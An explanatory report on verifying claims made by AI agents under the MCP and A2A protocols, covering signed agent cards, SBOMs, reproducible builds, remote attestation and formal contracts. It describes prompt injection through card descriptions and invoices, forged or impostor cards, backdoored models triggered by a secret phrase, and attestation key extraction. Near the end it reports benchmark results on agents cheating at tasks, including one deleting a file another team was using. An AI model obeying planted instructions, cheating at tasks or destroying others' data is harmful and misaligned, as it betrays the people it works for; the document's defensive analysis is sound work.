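# Should Agent Interoperability Protocols Require Verifiable Claims About Behavior?

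## What agents can claim under today's protocols

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step towards a goal and carries it out by calling other software, such as to search a database, send a message or make a payment. Companies build agents on different models and platforms, and without a common format, every pair of systems from different makers needs a custom connection. An agent interoperability protocol is a shared set of message formats and rules that lets agents and tools from different makers find and use one another without those custom connections.

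Two such protocols are in wide use. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), from the AI company Anthropic, connects an AI application to outside tools and data sources. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, lets one agent discover another, hand it a task and receive the result. An agent can use both at once, taking on a job over A2A and doing it with tools it reaches over MCP.

Suppose a company's purchasing agent needs help with supplier invoices and finds an invoice agent whose description makes three claims: a named firm publishes the agent, the agent runs version 3.2, and it never pays more than €5,000 without approval. The company is the relying party, which means it decides whether to deal with the agent based on those claims. Anyone can write such a description under either protocol, and nothing in the protocol shows that it is true.

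### Who runs the protocols and who uses them

Both protocols now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation. The Agentic AI Foundation launched on 9 December 2025, the same day Anthropic donated MCP, according to its news list. A2A followed on 17 August 2026. According to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026), the foundation has grown from fewer than 40 members to more than 250, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI. Many of the firms that would have to comply with a stricter rule therefore belong to the foundation that would host the debate over it.

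Downloads of MCP's software development kits (SDKs), which programmers use to build on the protocol, are a rough measure of its adoption. The July 2026 release announcement put them at close to half a billion a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026), and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) described a fourfold rise within the year. Automated systems download the same package repeatedly, so these figures are a better guide to growth than to the number of people or companies using MCP.

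A2A's promoters count organizations instead. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) lists more than 150 backers, which measures support rather than use, but it also names live deployments. Huawei's phone assistant Celia uses A2A to hand tasks to agents inside apps. Google Cloud and PayPal are extending the protocol to shopping, with a separate protocol to authorize payments. Companies are thus already building something close to an agent that spends a stranger's money.

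### How a description reaches the model

In MCP, the AI application is the client and the program that offers tools is the server. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, sets out the exchange. The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns its tools, each with a name, an input schema and usually a description in ordinary language. The client then places the list in the model's context, the text that the model reads before it responds. When the model picks a tool, the client sends a `tools/call` request and passes the result back to the model. The server may change its list over time and should notify clients that have subscribed to such changes, but a client has no guarantee that the tools it reviewed earlier are still the same.

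A2A's counterpart to the tool list is the agent card, a machine-readable file in which a provider describes its agent's identity, skills and endpoints (the addresses where the agent accepts work). A client can fetch the card from a standard location on the agent's web domain, find it in a catalogue or have it preconfigured. The client's model may then use the card to decide whether to delegate work to the agent.

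The card matters so much because A2A deliberately lets agents keep their inner workings private. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets agents cooperate on the basis of declared capabilities, without having to reveal their memory, plans or tools. In *A2A v1.0*, a developers' guide on the foundation's site, Rohit Ghumare (2026) points out that attackers can also exploit the card. An attacker can copy a trusted card and change only the address where clients send work, or can plant instructions in the descriptions for the client's model to follow. Ghumare advises treating every card as untrusted input.

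### What A2A requires of a card

The invoice agent's card would name its publisher in the optional `provider` field. The version goes in a required field, but the provider enters the number and the protocol does not tie it to the running software. The €5,000 limit has no field of its own, so the provider would write it as free text in the description of the agent or of one of its skills.

The A2A Protocol specification requires each interface in the card to accurately declare its transport protocol and address. It is much looser about skills, describing a skill as "largely a descriptive concept" and a set of behaviors at which the agent is "likely to succeed". As Ghumare notes, skills have no defined semantics beyond names, tags and examples, so the client has to match tasks to agents using a model's judgment or a rule its developers wrote.

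Signatures are optional too. A provider MAY sign its card, and a client SHOULD verify at least one signature before trusting a card. A client that checks signatures MUST follow the exact steps that version 1.0 of the protocol set in March 2026.

The Agentic AI Foundation presents signed cards as a form of "cryptographic identity verification", but Ghumare says that signing protects the card against alteration and that the client must still decide whether to delegate work to the organization behind the key. Ghumare's account is more accurate, because an impostor can make a key and sign a card with it. The signature is evidence about the firm named on the card only once the client has an independent reason to connect the key with that firm.

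### What MCP lets a server claim about a tool

MCP goes further than A2A in defining a fixed vocabulary for claims about behavior. Since March 2025, servers have been able to attach annotations to a tool, including four yes-or-no hints. The maintainers' post on the Model Context Protocol blog lists the hints, their default values, and the client behavior each might support.

| Hint | Meaning when true | Default | Possible use by a client |
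|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | False | Skip the confirmation dialog |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may destroy or overwrite, rather than only add | True | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | False | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside entities, such as websites | True | Examine the output for untrusted content |

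If a server omits the annotations, as many do, a client should assume that the tool makes changes, possibly destructive ones, is unsafe to repeat and interacts with outside systems. These pessimistic defaults are sensible, but they mean that a server's developer can spare users the extra prompts only by making reassuring claims, and a dishonest developer has at least as much reason to make them as an honest one.

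The current specification places the safeguard on clients, which "MUST consider tool annotations to be untrusted unless they come from trusted servers". The Model Context Protocol draft of the next revision keeps that sentence. The overview of the previous revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025) applied the same caution to descriptions of tool behavior in general. Model Context Protocol's *Record Class McpSchema.ToolAnnotations*, in the documentation for the Java kit, states more bluntly that clients should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers.

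So the rule requires the reader of a claim to doubt it but does not require its author to prove it. It also does not specify which servers deserve trust. According to the maintainers, most clients treat a server as trusted once the user installs it. In those clients, installing a server makes all its hints trusted, even though nobody has checked them.

MCP provides a check for one kind of claim. A server may publish an output schema, which describes the form of a tool's results. It MUST then return results in that form, and the client SHOULD validate them. If an invoice tool's schema defines the amount as a number but the tool returns a word, the client can catch the error by itself. The client cannot use the schema to check whether the amount is correct, or what else the tool did while producing it.

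### Hints and contracts

During review of the original proposal for MCP's tool annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, a co-creator of MCP, agreed that the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered what a client could do with a flag it could not trust. Basil Hosmer concluded that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even the tool's display title.

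They compromised by making every annotation a hint. Clients would have to distrust hints by default, and each client would decide how much weight to give them based on what it knew about the server. Hints are therefore still useful within a single organization. A company that runs its own servers behind a login can let `readOnlyHint` turn off a confirmation dialog, because it has other reasons to believe the hint. A client has no such reasons to believe an unknown server, so the same hint doesn't justify skipping the dialog, which is sensible only if the hint is true.

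In the Model Context Protocol post, the maintainers proposed a test for future annotations: "Is it a hint or a contract?" A hint informs a decision and remains useful even if some servers get it wrong, while a contract has value only if it is enforced. The maintainers argued that an annotation that is useful only when true belongs in the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime, and that clients should rely on controls such as sandboxes and network restrictions for their safety guarantees.

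By this test the invoice agent's €5,000 limit is a contract, and for that claim the maintainers' advice is good. The company could give the agent a payment credential that the company's bank will not honor above €5,000 without a second approval. The bank would then enforce the limit whether or not the agent's description was truthful, so no one would need to prove anything about the agent.

This works because the company controls the money. It cannot similarly enforce a promise that the agent will delete the invoices after use or not share them with other firms. The invoice agent is probably hosted on its provider's machines, so the company never holds its software and cannot put it in a sandbox. Enforcing a promise about what happens on those machines would require a control in the runtime, which belongs to the provider that made the promise.

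For the approval half of the claim, A2A gives an agent a way to ask for permission, but the agent decides when to ask. It can move its task into the `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED` state, explain what it needs and wait for the client or a human to respond. If it pays €6,000 without entering that state, the client receives no message showing that it should have asked for approval.

### Three kinds of claim

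The invoice agent's claims look much alike on the card, each a few words of text, but they differ in what it would take to check them.

The name of the publisher is a claim of identity, and checking it means connecting the agent to a firm. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) offers little help, since a server chooses its own name and the specification warns that two servers may share one. "Version 3.2" is a claim of software content, and the evidence for it has to come from the program's files or the machine that runs them. The payment limit is a claim of conduct. It covers every payment the agent will ever make, including payments on invoices not yet written. MCP's four hints are also claims of conduct.

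Proving one kind of claim does not prove another. A genuine firm may be running version 2.9 instead of 3.2, and an impostor may be running an exact copy of 3.2. Even the right version from the right firm may one day pay €9,000 because of a sentence hidden in an invoice. Language models follow instructions in the material they read, and cannot reliably distinguish their user's instructions from an attacker's.

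Five mechanisms are candidates for a requirement:

- A signed manifest is a description of an agent or tool with a digital signature that shows who issued it and that nobody has altered it.
- An SBOM (software bill of materials) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software.
- A reproducible build is a build process by which anyone can turn the same source code into a bit-for-bit identical program.
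- Remote attestation is hardware-signed evidence, which another party can check from a distance, of which software a machine has loaded.
- A formal contract is a precise statement of allowed inputs, actions and results that a program can prove or enforce.

Signed manifests chiefly concern identity. SBOMs, reproducible builds and remote attestation concern software content, and only formal contracts address conduct directly.

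### What a requirement would change

Both specifications use capitalized words to show how binding each rule is. A2A takes these words from RFC 2119, which defines them for internet standards. MUST marks an absolute requirement, SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for good reason after weighing the consequences, and MAY marks an option.

A2A currently says that agent cards MAY be signed, so an unsigned card for the invoice agent is valid, and a client that rejects it is stricter than the protocol. If the MAY became a SHOULD, the provider would need a reason to omit the signature but would not have to give that reason to anyone. If it became a MUST, the unsigned card would violate the specification, and a client could cite the violation when refusing to deal with the agent.

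Clients might not refuse in practice. The foundation hosts the specifications but does not handle the messages agents exchange, so a rule binds only if someone else turns away agents that break it. That could be the client, a catalogue that declines to list the agent or a cloud platform that declines to host it. Developers already depart from an unenforced recommendation in MCP. Its specification says there SHOULD always be a human able to deny a tool call, but its maintainers report that developers of autonomous agents treat confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxing.

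The MCP specification does require clients to reject tools for some faults in their definitions. A tool's definition can mark certain inputs for copying into the headers of a web request, and the names of those headers must follow a strict syntax. A client that uses MCP's standard web transport MUST drop any tool whose definition breaks that syntax, even if the only error is a stray space in a header name. The client does not have to drop a tool that is labeled read-only but deletes files.

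In A2A, an agent's provider can mark an extension to the protocol as required, and the agent MUST then return an error to a client that does not support it. A client cannot require an extension in this way. If it requests a version of an extension that the agent does not support, and the agent's provider has not marked the extension as required, the agent SHOULD ignore the request for the extension and continue. A client that wanted proof of a claim could still use other agents, but if it did so alone, it would lose access to agents that its competitors still used.

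New rules also take time to reach working software. According to Ghumare, A2A's JavaScript kit reached version 1.0 four months after the specification did. Under its charter, the Model Context Protocol's Tool Annotations Interest Group can only make recommendations, and changes to the protocol's rules must go through a formal proposal procedure.

Even a client that is willing to refuse an agent over a violation must be able to detect the violation. It can detect a missing signature or a malformed header before it sends the invoice agent any work. But if the agent breaks its promise about the €5,000, the company may find out only from its bank statement.

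## What signed manifests, SBOMs and reproducible builds prove

Signed manifests, SBOMs and reproducible builds each provide evidence about an artifact, which may be a description, a parts list or a program. None of them involves observing the agent at work. How much the company can learn from them about its invoice agent depends on how reliably the artifact is linked to the firm named on the card and to the program that actually handles the invoices.

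### Signing an agent card

A digital signature relies on a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key, which anyone can use to check that the holder of the private key signed a particular sequence of bytes. Changing a single byte makes the check fail.

That strictness is awkward for agent cards, because JSON, the text format they use, allows many spellings of the same content. A catalogue that stores a card might reorder its fields or change the spacing, and the signature would break even though the meaning had not changed. A2A therefore uses a canonical form, a single agreed spelling that the signer and the client can each work out for themselves. The rules come from Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman's *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*: remove the whitespace between elements, sort the fields by name, and write every number in one fixed way, so that 4.50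 becomes 4.5. Part of the invoice agent's card might start out like this:

```json
{
  "version": "3.2",
  "name": "Invoice Agent",
  "description": "Never pays more than €5,000 without approval"
}
```

In canonical form it becomes a single line:

```json
{"description":"Never pays more than €5,000 without approval","name":"Invoice Agent","version":"3.2"}
```

A2A adds its own rules about empty fields. For example, the signer drops optional fields that nobody set but keeps required fields even when they are empty. Verification can fail if the signer and verifier apply these rules even slightly differently. One open-source verifier kept empty fields that it should have dropped, so it rejected cards that A2A's Python kit had signed correctly.

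The whole procedure has six steps:

1. The provider removes any existing signatures from the card and puts the rest in canonical form.
2. It writes a short header that names the signing algorithm and, in a field called `kid`, the key. The header may also include `jku`, a web address where clients can find the public key.
3. It signs the header and the card together with its private key, and attaches the result to the card.
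4. It publishes the public key.
5. The client fetches the card and looks up the public key, either through `kid` and `jku` or in its own store of trusted keys.
6. The client removes the signature, works out the canonical form again and checks the signature against it.

Signing and checking a server's description takes almost no computing time, and the effort goes into managing the keys. *Cartograph* (Agyemang, Agyare et al., 2026), a system that helps agents find MCP tools, signed descriptions of 22 servers in under 50 milliseconds and checked each one in less than a millisecond.

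If the check succeeds, the client knows that nobody has altered the card since it was signed. An encrypted web connection protects the card only while it travels between machines. AG2's *Card Signing*, a guide for users of an agent-building framework, points out that a signature stays with the card, so a client can still check it after saving the card or receiving it through a catalogue.

### Whose key is it?

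An impostor who has copied and altered the firm's card can sign it with a new key, put the public key on its own web server, and write that server's address in the `jku` field. A client that follows the address will fetch the impostor's key, and the signature check will succeed.

*JSON Web Signature (JWS)* (Jones, 2015), the standard behind A2A's signatures, requires the recipient to authenticate where a key came from, since otherwise it cannot know who signed. Clients must also fetch the key over an encrypted connection and verify the server's identity, but this only establishes which web domain supplied the key, and an impostor can obtain a valid certificate for its own domain.

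The IETF, which publishes internet standards, has stricter guidance for JSON Web Tokens, a related format for signed statements. If a token names an issuer, the recipient must check that the key belongs to that issuer and reject the token if it does not. The guidance also warns against blindly following a `jku` address, because an attacker can use it to make the recipient's server send requests wherever the attacker chooses, and suggests using a list of allowed addresses. A2A's verification steps do not include checking that the key belongs to the firm in the card's `provider` field, and the sample code in Ghumare's guide puts the key address on the agent's own host.

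A key address is still useful to a client that already knows the firm's domain from a contract or earlier dealings. If `jku` points to that domain, the signature connects the card to whoever controls it. The client could also get the public key directly from the firm and ignore `jku`.

Another route is the certificate system that Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* (2026) describes for agents on Kubernetes, a widely used platform for running software on many machines. The platform gives each approved agent a certificate, and the signature on the agent's card includes the certificate chain. A verifier follows the chain to an authority it trusts. This works well within one organization, which can run the authority itself. A purchasing company dealing with a stranger's agent must first decide whether to trust the authority that vouched for the stranger.

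Optional signing weakens all these arrangements. If a client accepts unsigned cards, an attacker can alter a signed card and delete its signature. AG2's framework therefore rejects every unsigned card once a developer turns on checking. The developer can then use only agents whose providers sign their cards, which A2A doesn't require. This is the best argument for mandatory signatures, although the impostor's method would still work if clients accepted signatures from unknown keys.

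### Replacing and revoking keys

A2A lets a card carry several signatures so that providers can replace their keys without interruption. During the changeover, the provider signs with both the old key and the new one. AG2 accepts a card if at least one signature is valid, so clients that know either key can still verify the card.

That overlap is useful for a planned replacement but dangerous after a theft, because the thief can sign new cards that any client still trusting the stolen key will accept. A2A forbids clients to use expired or revoked keys, but its signing rules do not specify how a client learns that a provider has revoked one. The provider can delete the key from its published set, which helps clients that fetch the set each time. A client with a saved copy may keep accepting the stolen key until someone updates that copy.

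A2A also defines no expiry date for card signatures. A signed card for version 3.1 therefore still passes verification after the firm releases 3.2, and an attacker could serve the old card to a client that has no other way of knowing which is current.

Mistakes in key management also look like attacks. AG2 gives the same error message when someone has altered the card, when the client has the wrong key and when the signing algorithm is not on the client's approved list. A company that sees this message after a key change can't tell from the message alone whether its own configuration is wrong or an intruder has altered the card.

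### What the firm's signature establishes

If the company has good reason to trust the key, the signature is strong evidence for the invoice agent's first claim, the name of its publisher. But *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol for payments by agents, notes that a valid signature shows only that someone used the key, not that its owner approved the content. An attacker might have stolen the key from a machine's memory or guessed it because the software generated it badly. Even without an attack, the publisher may sign text that none of its staff have read, because AG2 lets developers change a card for each request and signs every altered version automatically.

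For the other two claims, the signature shows only that the firm made them. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) stresses that a correctly signed card may still misrepresent what the agent can do. The firm can sign "version 3.2" while running 2.9, or sign the €5,000 limit without building anything to enforce it.

A signed false promise is more useful to the company than an unsigned one, because the firm that signed it will have trouble denying that it made the promise. If the agent pays €9,000 without approval, the company can produce the signed card in a dispute, though the money will already have gone.

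Someone other than the publisher can also sign a tool's description. In the system that Agyemang and colleagues built, the organization that deploys the tools has its own language model write new descriptions, and signs those instead of the publishers' versions. The organization knows its own key, and publishers can no longer gain business by writing flattering descriptions. But the model relies on what the server reports about its tools, without examining what they do, and the researchers state that the signature does not show the tool is benign.

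### What an SBOM lists

The idea of an SBOM comes from manufacturing, where a bill of materials lists a product's parts. According to *TAIBOM* (2025), which applies the idea to AI, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration formalized a version for software in 2018.

Two formats are in wide use. As *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) explains, SPDX comes from the Linux Foundation and is an ISO standard, while CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, and is a standard of the industry body Ecma. SPDX grew out of efforts to track software licenses and CycloneDX out of security work, but their core functions are now similar. A shortened CycloneDX list for the invoice agent might look like this, with an invented PDF library as its one component:

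```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.5",
  "metadata": {
    "component": {
      "type": "application",
      "name": "invoice-agent",
      "version": "3.2"
    }
  },
  "components": [
    {
      "type": "library",
      "name": "example-pdf-reader",
      "version": "2.4.1",
      "purl": "pkg:pypi/example-pdf-reader@2.4.1"
    }
  ]
}
```

The `metadata` section identifies the product, and each entry under `components` identifies one part. The `purl` field gives the part a standard name that other databases can match. A fuller entry would include a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents that changes if the file changes.

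The main use of an SBOM's component list is to search for known flaws. Suppose researchers discover that version 2.4.1 of the PDF library lets a malicious invoice take over the program that opens it. Once they publish the flaw in a public database, the company can search its SBOMs for that name and version and learn within minutes that the invoice agent may be at risk, without asking each provider. A match does not show that the agent is vulnerable, since it may never use the faulty function, and the search cannot find unreported flaws.

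### Lists for AI systems

An ordinary SBOM omits many of the parts that shape an agent's behavior. In *AIGen*, Pepe and D'Amici (2026) say that an AI bill of materials should include datasets, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), training pipelines and runtime dependencies. SPDX 3.0 has dedicated sections for AI and for datasets. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) adds a hash of the model file and a structured description of the training data to the CycloneDX 1.5 format.

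A list for an agent should also cover its tools and its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. The firm could raise the payment limit by editing one sentence of the prompt, without changing the model or any library.

An AI bill of materials can repeat errors in its sources. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) generated these lists for models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Its tool drew on public information such as each model's documentation, so if a publisher misdescribed its training data, the tool would copy the error into a machine-readable file. The study also checked that each list was valid JSON with the expected fields. That check was sensible for measuring completeness, but it doesn't test whether the information is true.

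*TAIBOM* describes tools that work out a program's components from its compiled code, package files or source code. The company in the example has none of these for a hosted agent, so it has to accept the provider's list. A signature on that list would only identify who is to blame for an omission.

An SBOM is therefore weak evidence that the agent is version 3.2, since the provider types the version number into the list just as it does into the card. It is not direct evidence of who published the agent or how the agent will behave. Two agents with identical lists may treat the same invoice differently, because a language model can choose different steps from one run to the next. If the list includes a component that checks payment limits, the company still does not know whether the agent consults it before every payment.

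### Rebuilding a program from its source

Programmers write readable source code, and a build process turns it into the program a computer runs, which is much harder to inspect. A firm could publish harmless source code but distribute a program built from different code, and its signature on that program would still be valid.

A reproducible build lets outsiders test whether a program matches its source. In principle they rebuild it and compare, but two builds of the same source usually differ for reasons unrelated to tampering.

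| Source of variation | How it gets into the program | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | The build tool records the current time | Use a fixed date, such as the date of the last source change |
| File paths | The compiler records the folder it ran in | Substitute a standard path |
| Ordering | Files reach the build tool in a different order on each machine | Sort the files first |
| Build environment | Another compiler version produces different code | Record the exact tools and install the same ones |

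Once the firm has removed these differences, it publishes the source code, the build instructions and the exact versions of its tools. Independent rebuilders follow the instructions on their own machines and publish the hashes of their results. If those hashes match the hash of the firm's program, the program that customers receive was built from the source that reviewers can read.

This comparison exposes a break-in that a signature would miss. Suppose attackers get into the firm's build server and add malicious code during the build of version 3.2. The firm then unknowingly signs the malware, as real companies have done. A client that checks the signature finds it valid, but a rebuilder working from the clean source gets a different hash. To avoid discovery, the attackers would have to corrupt every rebuilder, or a tool that all of them share, such as the compiler.

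A rebuild does not expose malicious code that is already in the source, because every rebuild reproduces it. Someone still has to read the source to find it. A firm that keeps its source secret could let an auditor rebuild the software, but its customers would then have to trust the auditor.

If the company held a copy of the invoice agent, a matching rebuild would be excellent evidence that the copy was version 3.2. It could also help verify the payment limit, depending on how the firm implemented it. If the limit is a line of ordinary code that blocks any larger payment until an approval arrives, a reviewer can read that line, and the rebuild shows that it is in the program. If the limit is a sentence in the system prompt, the reviewer learns only that the developer asked the model to respect it.

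### Build provenance

A firm that cannot make its builds reproducible, or does not want to share its source, can offer build provenance instead. This is a signed record of which source went into a program, which service built it and with what settings.

The open-source framework in-toto provides a common format for such records. Each record identifies a file by its hash and attaches a statement about it. A project's owner can also use in-toto to set out the permitted steps, such as testing and packaging, and name who may carry out each one. Whoever performs a step signs a list of the files that went in and came out. A client can then check that the output of each step matches the input to the next, to confirm that nobody swapped a file in between.

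SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how well a build's provenance is protected against forgery. The first build level requires provenance but does not require the builder to sign it. The second requires a hosted build service to generate and sign the provenance. The third also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep its signing key out of reach of the developers' build scripts, so that a developer cannot easily forge the provenance.

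With level 3 provenance, a client could reject a copy of version 3.2 that came from an employee's laptop or an unfamiliar source repository. The client would still have to trust the build service. An intruder who controlled the service could sign a false record, but independent rebuilders would notice that the program did not match its source. The two methods work well together because the provenance records which source and settings the rebuilders need to use.

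Red Hat is also exploring provenance for agent cards. Its engineers point out that an intruder in the build pipeline could put an altered card into a genuine agent, and checks on the agent's identity would still pass. They propose signing cards at build time through Sigstore, a service that issues short-lived signing certificates.

### Why models rarely reproduce

These methods cover an agent's ordinary code much better than its model. Training is a kind of build, with data and training code as the source and the model's weights as the result. But two training runs on the same data rarely produce identical weights, even when developers fix every random choice in advance.

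The main cause is rounding. Computers store most fractions approximately, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The graphics processors that train models split large sums among thousands of parallel operations, and the order in which these finish can vary from run to run. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so tiny differences accumulate over thousands of steps.

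Developers can force a fixed order of operations, which usually slows training, but a different chip or a new version of a mathematical library may still change the result. An outsider would also need the training data, which companies often keep private, and enough computing power to repeat the training run, which few could afford for a large model.

A practical rebuild of the invoice agent would therefore treat the model as a finished part. The provenance would record the hash of the model's weights file, and the rebuilders would confirm that the firm had packaged that file with the code. They would not learn whether the model's documentation describes its training data accurately, or whether someone had trained the model to approve invoices that contain a secret phrase. If the agent calls another company's model over the internet, the rebuilders have no weights to hash, because the program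 contains little of the model beyond its name and address.

### The hosted-agent gap

A client can compare hashes only if it has the file. Companies that install an MCP server on their own machines have it, and they can refuse to start the server if the hash doesn't match. The purchasing company only sends invoices to a web address and gets results back, so it has no file to check.

Suppose the firm has published the source of version 3.2, five independent rebuilders have obtained the same hash, and the firm has signed the provenance and the agent card. When the company sends its first invoice, the machine that receives it could still be running version 2.9, or version 3.2 with a different system prompt. The company would see no difference in any of the signed files.

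The company could ask the agent for the hash of its software, but the answer wouldn't prove which software the agent is running. The correct hash is public, so a provider running different software can program its server to return it.

The A2A Protocol specification recommends that clients verify the server's certificate, but this authenticates the web domain, not the program behind it. Red Hat's engineers write that nothing inherently ties the information on an agent card to the software serving it. Their own system partly addresses this by allowing only approved accounts on the platform to serve a given card. However, it approves the account that runs the software, not the software itself, and an outside client has to trust whoever operates the platform.

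To check that the running agent matches the published hash, the company needs a report from the provider's machine that the provider cannot forge. Remote attestation is meant to supply this report, signed by the machine's hardware.

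## What remote attestation and formal contracts prove

*RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) describes an architecture for remote attestation. It defines the roles and messages involved but leaves the exact message formats to others, so A2A would still need its own extension to carry attestation.

### One attestation exchange

The machine that runs the invoice agent is the attester, and the purchasing company is the relying party. A third party, the verifier, judges the technical evidence, so that the company doesn't need to know every chip and firmware version. The chip maker, a cloud operator or the company itself could run the verifier. One exchange might go like this:

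1. The verifier generates a nonce, a random number that nobody could have predicted, and the company passes it to the provider's machine.
2. A protected part of the machine gathers the measurements, which are hashes of the software the machine has loaded. At startup, each layer measured the next before starting it, from the firmware to the operating system to the agent.
3. The protected part signs the measurements and the nonce together with an attestation key, a private key that should never leave the hardware. The chip maker vouches for the matching public key.
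4. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the measurements with reference values, the hashes it expects. For version 3.2, these could be the hashes that independent rebuilders published.
5. The verifier signs its result and sends it to the company, which decides whether to send the invoice.

The nonce stops the provider from recording a report while running version 3.2 and replaying it after switching to 2.9. It shows that the hardware signed the report after the challenge arrived, though the measurements may date from a startup weeks earlier.

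Birkholz and colleagues also describe a "passport" arrangement, in which the attester obtains a signed result in advance and shows it to many relying parties. A provider could attach such a result to its agent card and save each client a round trip. The client would then need a limit on how old a result it accepts.

In either arrangement, a dishonest provider could keep one genuine machine to answer challenges and process the invoices on another. To prevent this, the attested program can create a fresh key pair in protected memory and include the public key in the signed report. The company encrypts its invoices with that key, so only the attested program can read them.

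Attestation covers only what the machine measured. If the agent loads its system prompt from a database after startup, the provider can edit the prompt without changing any measurement. To prevent this, the provider would have to include the prompt and the model's weights among the measured files, or have measured code check their hashes before using them. If it does, and the hardware is sound, attestation goes most of the way toward verifying a hosted agent's claim to be "version 3.2".

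### Confidential computing and its price

The protected part of the machine is usually a trusted execution environment (TEE), which the hardware isolates from everything else on the computer, including the operator's own system software. The hardware also encrypts the TEE's memory and detects tampering. Running software this way is called confidential computing. Intel's version for server processors is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Nvidia extends the protection to its graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the computation when a language model runs. When a GPU is included, the client checks two reports, one from the processor and one from the GPU.

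Confidential computing now causes only a small slowdown on well-configured systems. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) measured 4–8% lower throughput on Nvidia's H100 GPU, with the loss shrinking as inputs and batches grew. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found a loss of about 1–3% on the newer B200, comparing runs on a single machine and changing only the confidential mode.

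Standard software did much worse, with performance losses of 30–40% in some configurations. Asad and Grunseid traced much of the loss to the encrypted channel through which the processor sends instructions to the GPU. Each instruction took about 12 microseconds longer, and generating one step of text can require well over a hundred instructions. In a synthetic test, sending them one at a time made each step 2.4 times slower, while bundling them into a single submission cut the slowdown to 4%. A provider with the right software can therefore avoid most of the slowdown.

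Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, so the somewhat higher figures from Chrapek and Copik, at ETH Zurich, are a useful check. Neither result includes every effect a provider would notice. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that a larger model could reach its maximum load earlier in confidential mode, so a provider may need spare capacity. Asad and Grunseid left out attestation and startup time. *EnclaveX* (2026), which adds attestation to confidential inference, found that its attestation layer did not slow the model further after startup.

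### Attacks on attestation keys

All of this depends on the attestation key staying secret. Anyone who extracts it can sign a report that lists the measurements of version 3.2 while running different software.

In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a small device placed between a server's processor and its memory to observe the traffic. The Hacker News (2025) reported that they extracted attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted. They also used extracted keys to defeat Nvidia's GPU attestation, so an AI workload could run unprotected and still pass the check. Two attacks published shortly before, Battering RAM and WireTap, targeted machines with an older type of memory.

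SecurityWeek notes that the attacker needs physical access to the server, and Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) adds that the attacker must also control the operating system's kernel. These conditions would stop most outsiders but not a provider that owns its servers, and the provider is the party whose claim the company wants to check.

According to SC Media, neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue mitigations. Both companies regard physical attacks of this kind as outside what their products protect against. That position makes sense for customers who rent machines from a large cloud operator and worry mainly about other tenants or a software break-in, but it removes much of the assurance that attestation would give a company dealing with an unknown provider.

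The company can recover some assurance by asking where the hardware is. If the invoice agent runs in a major cloud operator's data center, the provider cannot easily open the server, and forging a report would take the operator's help or a break-in. Birkholz and colleagues address this problem by suggesting that a verifier can trust a list of specific devices instead of every device a manufacturer has made. An operator could supply such a list for its own data centers. A protocol that required only "attestation" would not distinguish between a server in such a data center and one the provider can easily open. It would also make chip makers gatekeepers, which is one objection to such a requirement.

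### From an attested model to its test results

An attested agent can still behave badly, because a model's hash identifies its weights without describing what they do. But if someone has tested exactly those weights, the company can use the hash to look up the results and treat them as evidence about the agent's behavior.

The security startup Gray Swan runs the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record with reports on 78 models. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case in which an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, released the same month as Neon, cheated in 18.6%, and the older Gemini 3.8 Flash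 in 62.8%. With differences this large between one developer's models, the company learns very little from a card that lists only "powered by Gemini".

The lookup works only for the exact model that Gray Swan tested. Providers often retrain a model on their own data or compress its weights to run it more cheaply, and either change alters its hash. Astra, Neon and Hydrogen are also closed models, whose weights stay with their developers. If the invoice agent calls Astra over the internet, the provider's hardware can attest to the program that makes the call, but only OpenAI's hardware could attest to the model that answers.

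Even with an exact match, the company can't multiply 0.8% by its number of invoices to predict how many will go wrong. The rates are averages over 25 scenarios with Gray Swan's tasks and tools. The invoice agent has a different system prompt and different tools, and an attacker may be writing some of the invoices. A high rate is a good reason to avoid a model, but a low rate is weaker evidence that the model is safe.

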